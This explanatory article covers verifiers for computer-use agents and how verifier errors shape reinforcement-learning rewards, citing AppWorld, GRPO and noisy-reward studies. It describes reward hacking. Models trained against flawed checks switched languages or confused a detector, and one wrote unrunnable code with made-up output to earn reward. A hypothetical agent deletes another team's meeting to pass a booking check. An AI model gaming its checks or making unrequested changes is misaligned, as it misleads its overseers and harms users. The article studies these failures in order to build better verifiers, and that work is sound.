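On the open web, an evaluator usually can't read the database behind a shop or an airline, so a language model has to judge the run from screenshots and the agent's actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes such a system, the Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues built at Microsoft Research with the browser company Browserbase.

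The system first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, from the task alone, because a model that has seen the run tends to write criteria that fit what the agent did. In later steps, the system matches screenshots to the criteria and awards the points.

A rubric written in advance can't list every way a task could go wrong. A rubric for buying a laptop might check the model and the price but not whether the agent also bought a warranty. Rosset and colleagues therefore added a separate pass through the run to look for unrequested actions with material effects, such as adding extra items to a shopping cart or enrolling in a service.

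The system gives each run two scores. The outcome is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available

A run is scored only on the criteria that apply to it. If a login page blocks an agent that has done everything else correctly, the agent can get full process credit even though the outcome is a failure.

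A side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure, but it lowers the process score only in proportion to its seriousness. Suppose an agent earns all 10 points on the original rubric. If the separate pass adds a 2-point criterion for an extra item left in the cart, the process score falls to 10/12, or 0.83. If it adds a 10-point criterion for an unwanted purchase, the score falls to 0.50. These point values are invented, but the process score shouldn't be the only result, because an agent could buy something the user didn't want and still get half the credit.

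Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs.

| Set of runs | Unsuccessful runs that the system passed | Successful runs that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 140 runs labelled in-house | 1% | 32% |
| 106 runs labelled by outside annotators | 8% | 31% |

The system rarely passes a bad run, but it fails almost a third of the good ones. Some of these failing verdicts may be correct, with the error in the labels. When the outside annotators saw the system's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure, because the system had found a problem they had missed. They may also have deferred to a confident explanation.

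These rates cover every kind of mistake, so we can't tell from them how many side effects the separate pass finds. Other evidence suggests that language models find few. Abrich cites AgentHorizon, a test of language-model judges, in which the judge that was best at finding side effects identified them in only 24.1% of the 232 runs that had them. When the evaluator can read the stored data, comparing the state before and after the run is a more reliable way to find the changes, and a judge can then help rate how serious each one is.

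### When the verdict becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat behavior that received a high reward. When an outcome check supplies the reward, the check's errors affect what the agent learns.

A common method, GRPO, runs the model several times on the same task and compares the rewards within the group:

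advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and runs with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has eight attempts at the kettle refund, and a pass earns a reward of 1. The table shows the advantage of each run under three checks.

| Runs in the group | Assertion that the refund row exists | Whole-state comparison | Closed-world check |
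|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct runs with the reference's note | +0.38 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| 2 correct runs with another wording | +0.38 | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| 1 run that issued the refund twice | +0.38 | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| 1 run that did nothing | −2.65 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

Using the assertion as the reward reinforces the double refund as much as the correct runs. Using the comparison discourages the double refund, but also discourages two correct runs because of their wording.

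None of these rewards makes the double refund worse than doing nothing, so an agent that is unsure what the user wants loses nothing by guessing. Abrich suggests subtracting a penalty for side effects from the reward, an idea from earlier work on AI safety. If a finished task earns 1 point and an unrequested change subtracts 0.3, a run with both earns 0.7, which is still better than the 0 points for stopping to ask. The penalty would have to exceed 1 to make asking the better choice, but a very large penalty could teach the agent to avoid acting at all.

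### Full reward for a duplicate write

The gap in AppWorld's tests affects the rewards in at least three published training methods. CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit each report training on 90 AppWorld tasks. This is the size of AppWorld's released training set, which includes the three work-dinner tasks whose tests accept a duplicate payment request. The methods calculate their rewards differently:

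- CANOPY gives 1 point if all the tests pass.
- Entropy-Preserving RL gives the fraction of tests that pass.
- ProCredit gives a reward for passing all the tests and adds credit for progress on tests that failed at the start.

All three depend only on the test results, so a run with a duplicate request earns the same reward as a correct run on every variant of the task. Abrich concludes that training would neither discourage nor encourage duplicate requests.

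The second half of that conclusion may not always hold. If requests sometimes time out, an agent that always sends each one twice may be more likely to get at least one copy through. It would then pass more often than an agent that sends each request once, and training would reinforce the habit. Abrich didn't train a model, so we don't know whether this happens.

Adding a count assertion to the work-dinner task's four tests would stop a run with a duplicate from earning the full reward. The run would earn 0 under CANOPY's formula but 4/5 under the one in Entropy-Preserving RL. Partial credit of this kind penalizes a side effect according to how many tests fail because of it, which has little to do with how serious it is.

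WorkArena's form check can judge an extra text field differently depending on when the agent fills it in. An agent that tried filling it in both earlier and last would get a higher reward for filling it in last, so training could teach it to do that instead of leaving the field empty.

### Random errors slow training down

Theoretical work on faulty rewards began with random errors, where every correct run has the same chance of a false fail and every wrong run has the same chance of a false pass. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived two corrections for this case in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. One adjusts the rewards so they are right on average, much as the Rogan–Gladen formula adjusts a benchmark score. The other adjusts the training updates and needs only the false-fail rate.

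Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors only slow learning or also change where it ends. With *a* as the false-fail rate and *b* as the false-pass rate, as before, the answer depends on

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

This is the same factor by which a check's errors shrink the measured differences between agents. In a simplified model of GRPO where every answer is either right or wrong, the share of wrong answers, *w*, changes at the rate

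d*w*/d*t* = −*η* × (*J*/*σ*) × *w*²(1 − *w*)²

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of change. Wrong answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative, and nothing improves if it is zero. Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards of a small Qwen model learning to write Python code and saw the same reversal at *J* = 0.

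The AI-written checks for VerifierBench's state tasks had an average *J* of about 0.13. According to the formula, a model that gets half its answers right would learn from such a check at about a sixth of the normal speed, but it would eventually do just as well.

That prediction is too optimistic because those checks didn't err at random. Many of them rejected every solution, so every run on those tasks gets 0 and the model learns nothing from them, however long training lasts.

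### Systematic errors can change what the model learns

A systematic error depends on what the model did, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a correct check. They introduced different errors into the check.

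| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Fails correct answers that use a common way of formatting formulas | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Fails all correct answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Passes wrong answers close to the correct one | Levels off too low |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
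| Passes any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The models could learn to avoid the false failures. When the check rejected English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other added repeated words that confused the language detector.

The false passes did more damage. When the check accepted near misses, almost every run got full reward by about step 50 of 500, so there was little left to learn from. Rewarding the words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because different habits came with each word. The model that opened with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, but the one rewarded for "python" wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output.

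A check's initial error rate didn't predict how much damage it did. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This check made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because it taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

Using a correct check once every 10 steps mostly repaired the training runs that had levelled off, but preventing the collapse required a correct check every second step.

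These experiments used arithmetic, and the results don't transfer directly to database tasks. Writing the word "python" was rewarded even without a correct answer, but sending a duplicate payment request doesn't spare an agent from sending all the requested ones. An unrequested change is more dangerous in training when it makes the task easier. For example, an agent that has to book a room for the budget review could delete another team's meeting instead of looking for a free room. A check that looks only at the budget review's booking would reward this every time, so training would probably make the agent do it more often.

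The false fails of whole-state comparison should have milder effects. If two flights tie and the reference always has the earlier one, the agent can learn to choose the earlier one, which is pointless but mostly harmless. If the reference contains something the agent can't predict, such as the exact wording of a note, nearly every correct run fails and the agent learns almost nothing from the task.

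Abrich cites a 2026 study on agent tasks, *Dose–response of verifier flaws in synthetic agentic RL environments*, in which making half of the training checks too permissive lowered the agent's true ability by 7 points.

### Training on whole-state verdicts in Thinkingbox

Li and colleagues used Thinkingbox's verdicts as rewards to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. The reward was 1 if a run passed and 0 if it didn't. The 187 training tasks were separate from the 507 in the benchmark.

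They first ran the untrained model on a larger pool of tasks and kept those it seemed to solve between 8% and 90% of the time. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every run gets the same reward, so tasks that are far too hard or too easy waste computing time. They also used GPT-5.4 to test whether the tasks were solvable, which probably removed some tasks with faulty references. Each training step used 18 tasks, with eight runs of each.

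The model's pass rate on the benchmark rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.31%. The standard errors are under 2 percentage points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The pass rate rose in all five businesses, by amounts ranging from about 4 points in the online shop to 15 in the bank's IT support.

The result shows that an agent can learn from whole-state verdicts, even though they don't identify which field was wrong. Li and colleagues didn't train a second model with targeted assertions on the same tasks, so we can't conclude that whole-state comparison is the better reward. They had also excluded tasks with several acceptable end states, where the comparison would produce the most false fails. We also can't tell from the overall pass rate whether the trained model makes fewer unrequested changes or just completes more of the requested ones.

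Abrich proposes training one model on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired ones, with the same amount of computing, and counting the duplicate writes as training proceeds. This experiment would come closer to an answer, and adding a third model trained with whole-state comparison would test the choice of check directly.
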